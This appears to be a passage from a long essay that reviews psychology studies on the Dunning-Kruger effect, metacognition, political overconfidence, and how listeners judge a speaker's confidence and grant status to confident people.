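Suppose ε is 0.4. Someone who gets 80% of the questions right will feel that she got 56% right, and someone who gets 30% right will feel that she got 46% right. A 50-point gap in performance becomes a 10-point gap in how well they feel they did. Such impressions are weak evidence of ability, so a good reasoner will stay close to her prior belief.

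A more optimistic prior raises everybody's estimate, while a larger ε flattens the line relating estimated scores to true scores. In the rational version of the model, ε is the same for everyone. In the dual-burden version, it falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

This bends the line, making it flatter among low scorers than among high scorers. The four points on a quartile graph can't show a bend this slight, so Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of participants. Their simulations, based on pilot data, suggested that even a study of 4,000 people would favour the dual-burden version only 82% to 85% of the time.

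The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and answered the closest available version of the 1999 grammar and logic questions. The study excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the instructions or who finished in under five minutes, which should have removed many who weren't trying. The remaining 3,515 participants for grammar averaged 10.17 right answers out of 20 and thought they had 12.49. The 3,543 for logic averaged 9.45 and thought they had 10.86. People with higher scores still gave higher estimates on average, so the lowest scorers weren't the most confident.

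These are the best-fitting values of ε, with the typical distance between each version's predictions and people's actual guesses (the root-mean-square error, worked out from the published totals):

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Rational version: ε for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Dual-burden version: ε at a score of 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Dual-burden version: ε at a score of 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
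| Typical error of the rational version, in questions | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| Typical error of the dual-burden version, in questions | 3.74 | 3.94 |

The dual-burden version clearly fits the data better than the rational version. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, is 29 points lower for grammar and 49 points lower for logic, where lower is better. With samples this large, the bend in the line is very unlikely to be due to chance.

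But the bend is tiny. In the fitted values for grammar, someone who scores 5 misjudges 8.5 of 20 answers, and someone who scores 15 misjudges 7.5. Neither version predicts individuals well. Predicting the average guess for everybody, regardless of score, would typically be wrong by 3.91 questions in grammar and 4.05 in logic, which is barely worse than either model. Most of the differences between people's guesses come from something other than their scores.

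Jansen and colleagues also had to infer ε from people's guesses about their total scores, because participants didn't judge individual answers. They acknowledge that differences in how firmly people hold their prior beliefs would produce very similar curves. Low scorers presumably guess more often, and people can't tell which of their blind guesses were right, so low scorers' ε could be higher even if they judged themselves as well as anyone could with so little information.

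### Having little information or using it badly

McIntosh and colleagues designed the study in *Skill and self-knowledge* to separate these two possibilities, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They gave 151 students and alumni, mostly from Edinburgh University, puzzles that each showed a grid of nine shapes with one missing, and asked which of two shapes completed it. After 48 puzzles that measured their skill, participants did another 90 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (very uncertain) to 4 (very certain).

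Ratings like these show how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *How to measure metacognition* (2014) explains that sensitivity rises with performance on the task. Someone who is only guessing which shape is correct can't tell whether she guessed right. To find out whether she judges herself badly, researchers have to compare her sensitivity with the level expected from her performance.

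Researchers first calculate d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person's answers distinguish correct shapes from incorrect ones. They then calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would produce her confidence ratings if she made full use of her information. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1, only half of what she knows about the puzzles informs her confidence. If both are 0.5, she knows little about the puzzles, but her confidence makes full use of what she does know.

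Sensitivity rose with performance (the rank correlation was 0.66), but efficiency's correlation with performance was −0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the low scorers had less information but seemed to use it about as well as everyone else.

Low scorers were less confident than high scorers, even after adjusting for their lower accuracy. The two groups were about equally unsure when they were wrong, but high scorers were much surer when they were right. On these puzzles, then, less skilled people were worse at recognising their correct answers but no worse at doubting their errors.

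Participants' guesses about their total scores also fit the rational account. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, their scores averaged 77.5 but their guesses averaged 62.4. High scorers underestimated themselves by more than low scorers overestimated themselves, which reverses the imbalance found in 1999. This would happen if uncertain people all moved toward a common guess that was too low, as it was here. The dual-burden account gives no particular reason to expect this pattern.

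McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the dual-burden account, but they have refuted only a strong version, in which unskilled people are worse at the *process* of judging themselves. Their data support the weaker version, in which people who know less have less to judge by. They also used a path analysis, which splits a relationship into the routes that might produce it, and found that nearly all of the link between skill and overestimation ran through the performance score. Some of that is arithmetic, because overestimation is calculated by subtracting the score from a person's estimate of it. The other route is more informative, because people with lower sensitivity overestimated themselves slightly less, other things equal, whereas the dual-burden account predicts that they would do so more.

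The weakest participants were barely better than chance but gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3 out of 4, when perfect calibration would seem to require a rating near 1. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best participants gave about the same rating when they were wrong, so 2.3 may just be how people express not knowing. That seems plausible, but asking for percentages would have been a better test.

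### Following the wrong rule

People who know little about a shape puzzle usually realize they are guessing. McIntosh and colleagues allow an exception for people who consistently follow a mistaken rule, who may be wrong and very sure.

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021), a study using this test, found that such intuitive errors predict overconfidence. Using a wrong rule might also explain why the bottom quarter of participants misjudged their own performance so badly on the card puzzles in the 1999 study.

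The neighbour who gives advice about aspirin is this kind of speaker. He remembers a rule that doctors really did give, so he isn't guessing, and his answer matches what he knows when he checks it.

### How sure low scorers are of their own estimates

People may overestimate their scores and still suspect that their estimates are wrong. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, studied 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates who had taken a quiz worth 10% of their course grade. The students estimated their scores out of 100, then rated their confidence in those estimates on a five-point scale.

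| Quarter, by score | Actual score | Own estimate | Sureness of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 46.9 | 71.0 | 3.2 |
| Second | 64.3 | 77.0 | 3.4 |
| Third | 75.7 | 81.6 | 3.7 |
| Top | 88.8 | 86.2 | 3.9 |

The lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores by 24 points, but they also gave the lowest estimates and were the least sure of them. Two earlier studies had also found that low scorers were less sure of their estimates.

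Coutinho and colleagues focused on the differences within each quarter. In the top quarter, students whose estimates were further off were less sure of them, but in the bottom quarter such students were more sure. For each extra 20 points of error, their sureness was about 0.4 higher on the five-point scale, though the size of the error explained only 6% of the variation in sureness. Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for the dual-burden account.

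Both results could have a simpler explanation, however. In every quarter, students who gave higher estimates were surer of them. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter had guessed too high, so a higher estimate there meant a larger error. Top students had guessed slightly too low on average, so their higher estimates tended to be closer to the truth. Even so, the weak students who made the largest errors were no less sure of their estimates.

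Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, asked 383 undergraduates to judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their correct and incorrect answers. This conflicts with the Edinburgh results, where low scorers were unsure of both. The subject tested may explain the difference, since a language learner can apply a wrong rule with full confidence. The finding fits the dual-burden account, but telling whether these students judged themselves badly or just knew too little English to do better would require a measure of efficiency.

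### Political knowledge

Politics seems like a good subject for studying people who can't see their own errors. Someone can be wrong for years about which party controls the House of Representatives without anything in daily life exposing the mistake.

*People with less political knowledge think they know a lot about politics* (Dolan, 2018) describes experiments by the political scientist Ian Anson with 2,606 American adults. Those who knew little about politics overrated their knowledge, and they overrated it more when Anson brought their party loyalties to mind. The dual-burden account can't easily explain this increase, because thinking about their party doesn't change what people know. It may well change what they expect of themselves, which would be a shift in the prior in Jansen and colleagues' model.

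*Americans' Knowledge Deficit, and Confidence Surplus, about Politics* (Anson, 2022) describes a later experiment in which 1,209 people took a short political quiz and about 70% of them overrated their knowledge. Some then read statements correcting common political falsehoods, such as the belief that the US spends 18% of its federal budget on foreign aid, when the real figure is under 1%. The overconfident people in this group could report what they had read but became no more sceptical of the falsehoods. Others, before reading the corrections, got a "reality check" that told them their quiz score and how they ranked among 1,000 of their peers. The overconfident people in that group did become more sceptical.

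So at least some overconfident people can accept that they did badly once someone tells them. But no group got the reality check without the corrections. The people humbled by the reality check may have learned from the corrections, or may have become warier of any political claim.

Dolan (2026), in *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*, describes a study by Erika Fulton and colleagues, *Metacognitive Monitoring of Political Facts* (2026), in which 216 Americans predicted their performance on a test of political facts and then rated their confidence in each answer. They were somewhat overconfident on average, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest among those who knew least. Conservatives were more overconfident than liberals, but at high levels of knowledge the two groups judged their own knowledge about equally well, and knowledge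 predicted the accuracy of these judgments better than political orientation did. The largest group of participants was well calibrated or underconfident, so a minority must have produced much of the average overconfidence.

Popular accounts can easily overstate this study's findings. The abstract reports only that people with the least political knowledge are the most *over*confident, but Stewart-Williams, who reproduces it in *The People Most Confident in Their Political Views Know the Least*, writes that they are the most confident. The study's questions were also about checkable facts, such as how many votes a bill needs to pass, not political views.

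In politics too, people can be worse at a task without being worse at judging themselves. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues had people rate headlines as true or false and say how confident they were each time. Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, but were no more aware of how well they were doing.

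Learning more seems to narrow the gap between confidence and knowledge. *Calibrating Confidence* followed students through an introductory course on American government and found that both their knowledge and their confidence rose, while the gap between the two shrank on average. Low skill may also hide people's errors less than these studies suggest, since Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much*, found that poorly informed people generally recognise how little they know.

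### Who talks about politics

Misjudging one's own knowledge affects other people only if one speaks. In *Is It What You Know or What You Think You Know?*, Dreston, Halversen and Weeks (2025) surveyed 1,800 US adults, and 1,265 of them again later. People who thought they knew a lot about politics were more willing to discuss it with political allies, opponents, people close to them and acquaintances. People who actually knew a lot were more willing only when the other person was an ally or someone close to them.

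Dreston and colleagues found no link between how much people know about politics and how willing they are to discuss it with acquaintances or political opponents. So when an acquaintance or opponent starts talking politics, it is a sign that he thinks he is well informed, but not a sign of how much he knows.

Lowering people's opinion of their own knowledge would not necessarily make them speak less. *Partisan, Humble Thyself* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,049 people in which messages encouraging humility made partisans more willing to communicate with the other side. The messages also made them less hostile to that side, which may have mattered more than any change in how knowledgeable they felt.

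How people think a political conversation went may affect whether they start another. In *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations*, Combs (2026) analysed two experiments from early 2020 in which strangers discussed politics through a messaging app. In one, Democrats and Republicans tried to persuade each other about immigration or gun control. In the other, pairs of Democrats tried to agree on which candidate had the best chance of beating Donald Trump. Combs compared how much people thought they had influenced their partners with how far their partners' opinions had actually moved.

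People could hardly tell whether they had changed their partner's mind. In both experiments, the less people knew about politics, the more influential they thought they had been, although knowledge made no difference to their actual influence. Feeling influential could encourage less-informed people to try again, since people who feel politically effective tend to take part more. But Combs also cites research finding that people who know little about politics are especially wary of discussing it.

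The better-informed speakers had no advantage, which is also a problem for listeners. Listeners' partners were anonymous and communicated only by text, so listeners could not judge them by credentials or tone of voice, and the better-informed speakers' knowledge did not make their messages more convincing.

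## How listeners use a speaker's confidence

Listeners can often tell how sure a speaker sounds, even when they can't tell from his message how much he knows. His confidence can be evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, shows how much weight to give it.

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. When a speaker says he is certain,

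new odds = old odds × (how often he says "certain" when right ÷ how often he says it when wrong)

Suppose a speaker says he is "certain" in 80% of the cases where he is right and 20% of the cases where he is wrong. He is then four times as likely to say it when he is right, so a listener who thought his claim was 50% likely to be true should now think it is 80% likely. If he hedges, which he does four times as often when he is wrong, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 20%.

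If he always says "certain", the fraction is 100 ÷ 100 = 1, and the listener should stay at 50%. If she still applies the first rule, she will go to 80%, which is 30 points too high.

In practice, the listener often can't tell which kind of speaker she is hearing. If half of all speakers follow the first pattern and half always say "certain", then speakers overall say it in 90% of the cases where they are right and 60% of the cases where they are wrong. The fraction is 90/60, or only 1.5, so hearing the word should raise her confidence that the speaker is right from 50% to 60%. People who always sound certain therefore make the word less useful even when an honest speaker says it.

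The starting odds matter too. A less-informed speaker might be right about only one medical claim in five. Even if he follows the first pattern, saying "certain" raises the odds that he is right fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. His certainty is sincere and informative, but he is still wrong half the time when he expresses it.

When two speakers contradict each other, the listener can also use the doubts of the less confident one. Suppose exactly one of them is right, the listener has no idea which, and one says "certain" while the other hedges. If both follow the first pattern, the certainty and the hedging each favour the surer speaker by 4 to 1, which gives combined odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. If the surer speaker always says "certain", his certainty adds nothing, but the other's hedging still favours him by 4 to 1. This reasoning goes wrong when people hedge for some reason other than being likely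 to be wrong, as the pharmacist does about aspirin.

An eyewitness's confidence can indicate accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when police test witnesses properly, those who are highly confident in their first identification of a suspect are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence are prone to error. This conclusion applies to the first identification because repeated questioning can make a witness more confident later.

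### When both people want the right answer

Thomas and McFadyen, who first proposed the confidence heuristic, meant it for situations where two people want the same outcome, one has better information, and neither can easily share their information directly. They showed mathematically that if people express confidence in proportion to how good their information is, and believe each other in proportion to the confidence expressed, they will reliably settle on the best option.

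Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of students. In the first experiment, 28 pairs looked at the same nine photographs of suspects. Each partner also had a computer-generated likeness of the criminal that the other couldn't see. One partner's likeness strongly resembled one of the suspects, and the other partner's didn't strongly resemble any. The partners talked for up to two minutes, and then each chose a suspect. They earned 40p each if both chose the guilty one, 20p each if both chose the same innocent one, and nothing if they chose differently.

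The second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes. The partners had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, but they saw different versions of the third shape, one that made the answer easy to see and one that left the viewer guessing. The third experiment used the shapes again, but half the pairs sat in separate rooms and communicated by instant message.

| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, half by message |
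|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the answer the better evidence pointed to | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Both chose another answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Partners chose differently | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Average confidence with good evidence | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with poor evidence | 57 | 68 | 71 |

In the faces experiment, people with a poor likeness chose the right suspect 60% of the time after talking to their partner. In a pilot study, people with the same poor likenesses and no partner chose correctly only 7% of the time. The conversations also did some harm, as people with a good likeness chose correctly 73% of the time alone but only 66% after talking.

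Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on a wrong face as a case in which the less-informed partner had persuaded the better-informed one. This probably exaggerates how often that happened. People with a good likeness picked a wrong face about 27% of the time even when they were alone, so some of them will have persuaded their partners to accept a wrong choice.

The results for shapes need the opposite caution, because partners choosing between only two options would often have agreed by luck. Going by the pilot results, partners who never spoke would both have chosen the right shape about 48% of the time and disagreed about as often. Talking removed most of those disagreements, and roughly nine in ten of those removed seem to have ended with the right shape. That is still impressive, since some conversations consisted of little more than "A?", "A" and "Yeah".

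Instant messaging made no detectable difference, although Pulford and colleagues had expected it to work less well because it removes tone of voice, posture and facial expression. Who suggested an answer first did seem to matter. The better-informed partner suggested first on 73% of trials, and people who suggested answers first more often also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was good (a correlation of 0.40) or poor (0.43). Merely speaking first had no clear link with persuasion. People who spoke first without giving an answer were often asking what the other person thought.

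Suggesting an answer quickly is a useful signal only if people who don't know hold back. In the third experiment, people with poor evidence were more persuasive if they had dominant personalities or were less open to new experiences, but neither trait made a difference among people with good evidence. In the faces experiment, better-informed people seemed less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence between them and their partners was under about 25 points, though Pulford and colleagues treat this only as a possible trend.

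These experiments varied the quality of people's evidence but did not vary their confidence separately. They show that knowledge, confidence and persuasion tend to go together, but not how much of the persuasion came from confidence. Someone with a good likeness could also have persuaded others by describing details such as the suspect's ears and eyebrows. The payments gave people another reason to give way, because agreeing on an innocent suspect still earned 20p, while holding out earned nothing.

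The payments also made bluffing pointless, since a student who talked her partner out of the right face would have cut her own earnings from 40p to 20p. Many public speakers, by contrast, gain when people believe them, whether or not they are right. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but the customer has little reason to trust his confidence. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers make much the same point about politicians, who have an incentive to seem surer than they are.

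### When the speaker turns out to be wrong

According to the calibration hypothesis, confident speakers lose more credibility than cautious ones when they are shown to be wrong. This gives even a speaker who doesn't share his listeners' interests a reason not to overstate his confidence if they can catch his mistakes.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how confidence affects a witness's credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first of their two experiments, as described in Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got a detail wrong, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the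 victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when a prosecution witness made the mistake but admitted being uncertain as when the witness was confident and made no mistake.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and found the uncertain witness more credible.

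The mistake changed which account people believed, even though it had nothing to do with the accident, because people could learn something from it about how far to trust each witness's confidence. A speaker who hedges and is wrong can even become more persuasive when he is later confident. Suppose a listener thinks that a speaker is equally likely to follow the 80-and-20 pattern or to say "certain" every time. If he says "certain" and is wrong, the chance that he always says it rises from 50% to 83%, and his next "certain" should raise her belief in his claim from 50% to only 53%. If he hedges and is wrong, she learns that he doesn't always say "certain", so the next time he says it, her belief should rise from 50% to 80%.

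MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people initially treat a speaker's confidence as a good sign that he is right, and revise this presumption when they see how his confidence compares with his accuracy. The initial presumption is close to the confidence heuristic, and the two ideas lead to the same prediction until listeners get feedback.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined when each idea applies. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, they received advice from an adviser who, they were told, had seen a full-body picture. The adviser was fictional, which let the researchers set confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average that the weight fell within a particular ten-pound band, and cautious ones were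 30% sure. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. As the calibration hypothesis predicts, confidence helped advisers who had been right and hurt those who had been wrong. Advisers who had been right scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if cautious, while those who had been wrong scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if cautious.

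Accuracy affected advisers' credibility far more than calibration did. Participants rated a cautious adviser who was right well above one who was wrong, even though the first was badly calibrated, being only 30% sure but right five times out of five, and the second had good reason for his doubts. When Sah and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment in their second study, caution did not significantly reduce the credibility of advisers who were right.

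The test was also unusually favorable to the calibration hypothesis, because few real speakers reveal poor calibration so clearly. If a speaker's claims of 95% confidence were well calibrated and his errors were independent, he would be wrong five times in a row in about one of every three million sets of five claims.

Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their guesses towards the advice. For the last five photographs, the adviser gave no confidence level and participants got no feedback. Participants moved their guesses 84% of the way towards the advice if the adviser had been right before, and 54% of the way if he had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. So the overconfident adviser lost credibility, but he wasn't clearly less influential than an equally inaccurate adviser who had been cautious.

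### Good reasons for a false claim

A confident speaker may be wrong through no fault of their own. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, adapted the car-accident case to test whether listeners allow for this. Participants read statements from two witnesses, one confident and one not, who identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. They rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 after reading the statements, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and once more after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

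For 108 participants, the identification was wrong, but the real passenger turned out to be the man's identical twin. For another 109, it was right, but security footage showed that the witnesses couldn't have seen the passenger's face.

| | Witness | At first | After learning whether he was right | After learning about his evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good evidence | Confident | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
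| | Cautious | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Right, with poor evidence | Confident | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| | Cautious | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |

The confident witness who had mistaken one twin for the other regained most, but not all, of his credibility. The share of participants who believed him over the cautious witness fell from 63% to 22% when they learned of the error, and returned to 63% when they learned of the twin. The confident witness who had been right by luck ended up less credible than he had been at the start and less credible than the cautious witness.

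Listeners seem to judge whether the speaker had good reason to be so sure, which is sensible if they want to know how far to trust him next time. Few identifications involve identical twins, so listeners can infer little about the first witness's other claims from his error. The second witness, however, has shown that he will sound certain about a face he never saw.

Listeners judged the cautious witnesses leniently. The one who was right could have been more confident, but his ratings didn't suffer for his caution. Pozzi and Mazzarella suggest that a speaker who hedges hasn't committed himself to the claim, so listeners have less to hold against him. However, they are less inclined to believe him at first.

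The neighbour could use the same defence as the witness who was fooled by the twin, since his rule about aspirin came from doctors. A listener might reasonably forgive him for repeating it once. But the participants in these experiments learned exactly what the witnesses had seen, and the setting was a courtroom, where people expect to hear about evidence. In an ordinary conversation, a listener may have only the speaker's account of why he was so sure, and the speaker has an incentive to make it convincing.

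### When checking costs something

In all these experiments, participants learned whether the speaker was right without having to do anything. In the second study in *Cheap talk and credibility*, 377 people guessed weights from five photographs, again with advisers who were always right or always wrong. Some learned after each guess how accurate the adviser had been, and some never did. Others could pay one lottery ticket to find out, when a good guess earned them at most two tickets.

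These are the distances that people moved towards the advice, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference between confident and cautious advisers was small enough to be due to chance when people had free feedback. People who had no feedback adopted the confident adviser's estimate almost completely, although they didn't rate him especially highly. His credibility rating was 3.54, compared with 4.41 for a confident adviser whom people knew to be accurate, yet people followed the two about equally. People may find it easier to express doubt about an adviser on a questionnaire than to ignore him when they have no better information.

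People who followed an adviser they couldn't check may have been reasonable to do so. Someone who is 95% sure usually does know more than someone who is 30% sure, and the experimenters hadn't told participants that they had removed the link between confidence and accuracy. The participants were like the listener who applies the 80-and-20 rule, which is a good rule in general, to a speaker it doesn't suit because he always says "certain".

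The most worrying result is that people were less likely to check a confident adviser's advice. Among people who could buy feedback, 53% of those with a cautious adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. On average, they bought it 1.58 times out of five for cautious advisers and 0.63 times for confident ones. Whether the adviser was right made no difference.

Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow advice and less likely to discover that it was bad. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards cautious ones. Among those who bought it, the figures were 67% and 68%. Feedback may have stopped people from relying on confidence, but they chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

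Participants also had decent reasons not to buy feedback, but these applied equally to both kinds of adviser. A ticket was a high price, and the feedback arrived only after the participant had given a final answer, so it could help only with later photographs. If anything, participants should have checked the confident advisers more, since they were about to adopt those advisers' estimates almost unchanged.

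Free feedback may not expose overconfidence if it is hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, in which people compared two financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise or fall. Both always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated confidence 15 percentage points higher. People preferred the more confident adviser, even though they saw how the stocks had done. When a stock rose, the adviser who had given it an 80% chance looked better than the one who had said 65%. To see that he was overconfident, people would have had to tally all 24 forecasts and compare the result with his stated confidence, which is much harder than noticing that a speaker who is 95% sure is always wrong.

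### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

In most of these experiments, the speakers stated their confidence in words or numbers. People can also show confidence by how they sit and speak, and earlier research had found that people who showed it this way kept their standing even after others learned they had performed badly. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) set out to explain why.

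Participants chose between a confident and a cautious candidate as their partner for a task in which they would guess people's emotions from photographs. Their chance of winning $50 depended on their own score and their partner's. Some participants read what the candidates had said about their performance in a practice round. The confident one said he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one said he was probably below average. Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about themselves, for instance where they were from. The confident one spread his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke in a strong voice, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke timidly. All participants then learned that the candidates had done equally badly in the practice round, and chose again.

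The researchers repeated the experiment with a harder task (guessing ages), with women as the candidates, and with candidates whom participants met in person instead of on video. In the last version, both candidates had performed at an average level. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the confident candidate.

| | Words: before results | Words: after results | Manner: before results | Manner: after results |
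|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68 | 40 | 69 | 67 |
| Men, harder task | 59 | 36 | 69 | 66 |
| Women | 69 | 38 | 71 | 66 |
| Men, met in person | 60 | 37 | 66 | 65 |

Confidence made candidates attractive at first, whether they showed it in their words or their manner, but only confidence in words backfired. Poor results did lower the ratings of candidates who had shown confidence through their manner. In the first experiment, the confident man's average rating as a partner fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale. But the cautious man's rating also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45, so the confident man was still rated higher.

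Tenney and colleagues think the reason is plausible deniability. Someone who says he did better than most people is wrong if he didn't, but if he only spreads his arms and speaks loudly, nobody can say exactly what he claimed. In another experiment, both candidates insisted after the results that they had never been confident about the task. On a six-point scale of believability, the confident candidate was rated 3.63 if he had shown his confidence only by his manner and 2.33 if he had put it in writing.

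People held a man's confident manner against him when it was clearly about the task he had failed. Tenney and colleagues showed all participants the same videos, in which one man answered questions on a tablet with brisk nods and the other hesitated. They told half the participants that the men were doing the emotion task and the other half that they were rating products. After the poor results, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% in the first group but only from 77% to 63% in the second. His manner was identical in both, so its appeal can't explain why the second group forgave it more.

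The man in the second group may not have been overconfident, though. He might have been sure about products and had no opinion of his skill with emotions, which would have left him nothing to deny. The last experiment partly answers this. Participants watched two advisers recommend business decisions, and some participants watched with the sound off. Those who heard nothing judged the confident adviser to be surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), so they read his manner as confidence about the matter at hand. But his advantage mostly disappeared after both advisers were shown to have made one good decision and one bad one. The share who thought he was better at the job fell from 73% to 56%, which isn't reliably different from half, so his confident manner no longer clearly helped him. It did protect him from the reversal that other confident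 advisers suffered.

Overconfidence can therefore benefit a speaker when listeners never find out whether he was right, when finding out takes more effort or money than they want to spend, or when he never expressed confidence in a claim that could be shown to be false. It can also bring him social rank, which is itself a reward. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire on weather and sports forecasters, whose records are public. They think it is safer for political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, conditional and slow to be tested. Online, too, listeners may never learn whether a stranger's claim was right.

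A speaker who has made a plain claim and been caught can still try to create deniability afterwards. Tenney and colleagues give the example of someone who calls the test results inaccurate or dismisses the people who report them as "fake news", but they didn't test whether this works.

The neighbour doesn't need such tactics. He states his advice plainly, which should make a mistake easy to catch, but the woman can't tell from her own health whether he was right. She could look up the current guidelines in a few minutes. If she behaves like the people who were guessing weights, though, she is more likely to check the hesitant pharmacist's advice than the neighbour's.

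### Learning to doubt confident people

By age two, children prefer to imitate people who look sure of what they are doing. They learn to doubt confident people later, and researchers disagree about when.

Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, tested 662 children aged 3 to 12 in three experiments. In the first, children watched videos of two women naming the animals pictured inside closed boxes. One was certain ("It's a rabbit for sure!") and the other guessed. In some videos both women had looked inside the boxes, so the confident woman's certainty was justified. In others neither had looked, so the hesitant woman's uncertainty was justified. The children then said which woman was smarter and chose which one to learn from.

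Across the experiments, children from about the age of four preferred a confident person who had good reason to be confident over one who didn't. But even seven- and eight-year-olds didn't distinguish between people whose hesitation was justified and those whose hesitation wasn't. Similarly, when adults in Pozzi and Mazzarella's study learned about the witnesses' accuracy and evidence, their view of the confident witness changed much more than their view of the cautious one.

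Other studies found that the change happens later. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), advisers recommended blocks that would supposedly make a machine play music. Some were certain, and others said they were guessing. A different block was then shown to work better. Adults considered both an adviser's accuracy and whether the adviser's confidence had been justified. Four-year-olds considered only accuracy, and three-year-olds showed only limited signs of doing so.

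More recent work by Susan Birch, Rachel Severson and others, described in UBC Psychology's *New research*, suggests that children begin to think more critically about confident speakers by about age eight. Younger children tended to prefer learning facts from a confident person, even one who lacked knowledge or had been wrong before. This may not conflict with the earlier finding about four-year-olds, because choosing the better informed of two confident people is different from choosing a hesitant person over a confident one.

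Children also learn that confidence means different things in different subjects. In early results from the same group, Severson, Lau and colleagues (2017) found that children favoured the confident speaker on facts but the hesitant one on moral decisions, where hesitation may look like careful thought. Gelpí and colleagues describe a study by Kominsky and others in which five- and six-year-olds believed people who were confident about things nobody could know, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world. Older children believed confident people only about things someone could find out, such as the number of bones in a rabbit.

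Adults can lose this ability when their attention is divided. In a 2011 experiment described by Birch and colleagues, Tenney and others told adults and five- and six-year-olds about two witnesses who disagreed over who had hit a ball through a window. Both witnesses also got the colour of the ball wrong, but one had been sure of it and the other had said "maybe". The adults switched to the witness who had said "maybe", while the children stayed with the one who had been sure. When adults had to do a second task at the same time, they also stayed with the confident witness.

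## How overconfidence brings status and spreads in groups

In a group that meets repeatedly, such as a committee or a project team, confidence can bring a member status, meaning respect and influence from the others, as well as credibility. Members rarely see one another's test scores, so they judge competence by who answers readily, looks relaxed and speaks in a steady voice. If they then give the person who seems competent more say, he gets more chances to show the behaviour that impressed them.

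In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy proposed that overplacement brings people status. Researchers had usually explained it by people's wish to keep up their self-esteem. The first three of the paper's six studies found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. The fourth was a lens analysis, which compares the behaviours that go with a trait with those that observers treat as signs of competence. A steady voice, for example, can mislead a group if overconfident people tend to have one and observers take it as a sign of skill. The analysis showed that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent. The last two studies found that wanting status makes people more overconfident.

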